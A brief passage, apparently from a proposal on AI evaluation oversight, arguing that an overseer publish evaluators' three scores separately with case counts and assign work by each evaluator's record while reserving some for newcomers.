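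The overseer should publish the three scores separately, with the number of cases behind each. An evaluator might be excellent at finding hidden abilities but poor at predicting how people will misuse them, and a single grade would hide that. The overseer could then give more work to the evaluators with the best records in each subject, while reserving some for newcomers so that they could build a record.
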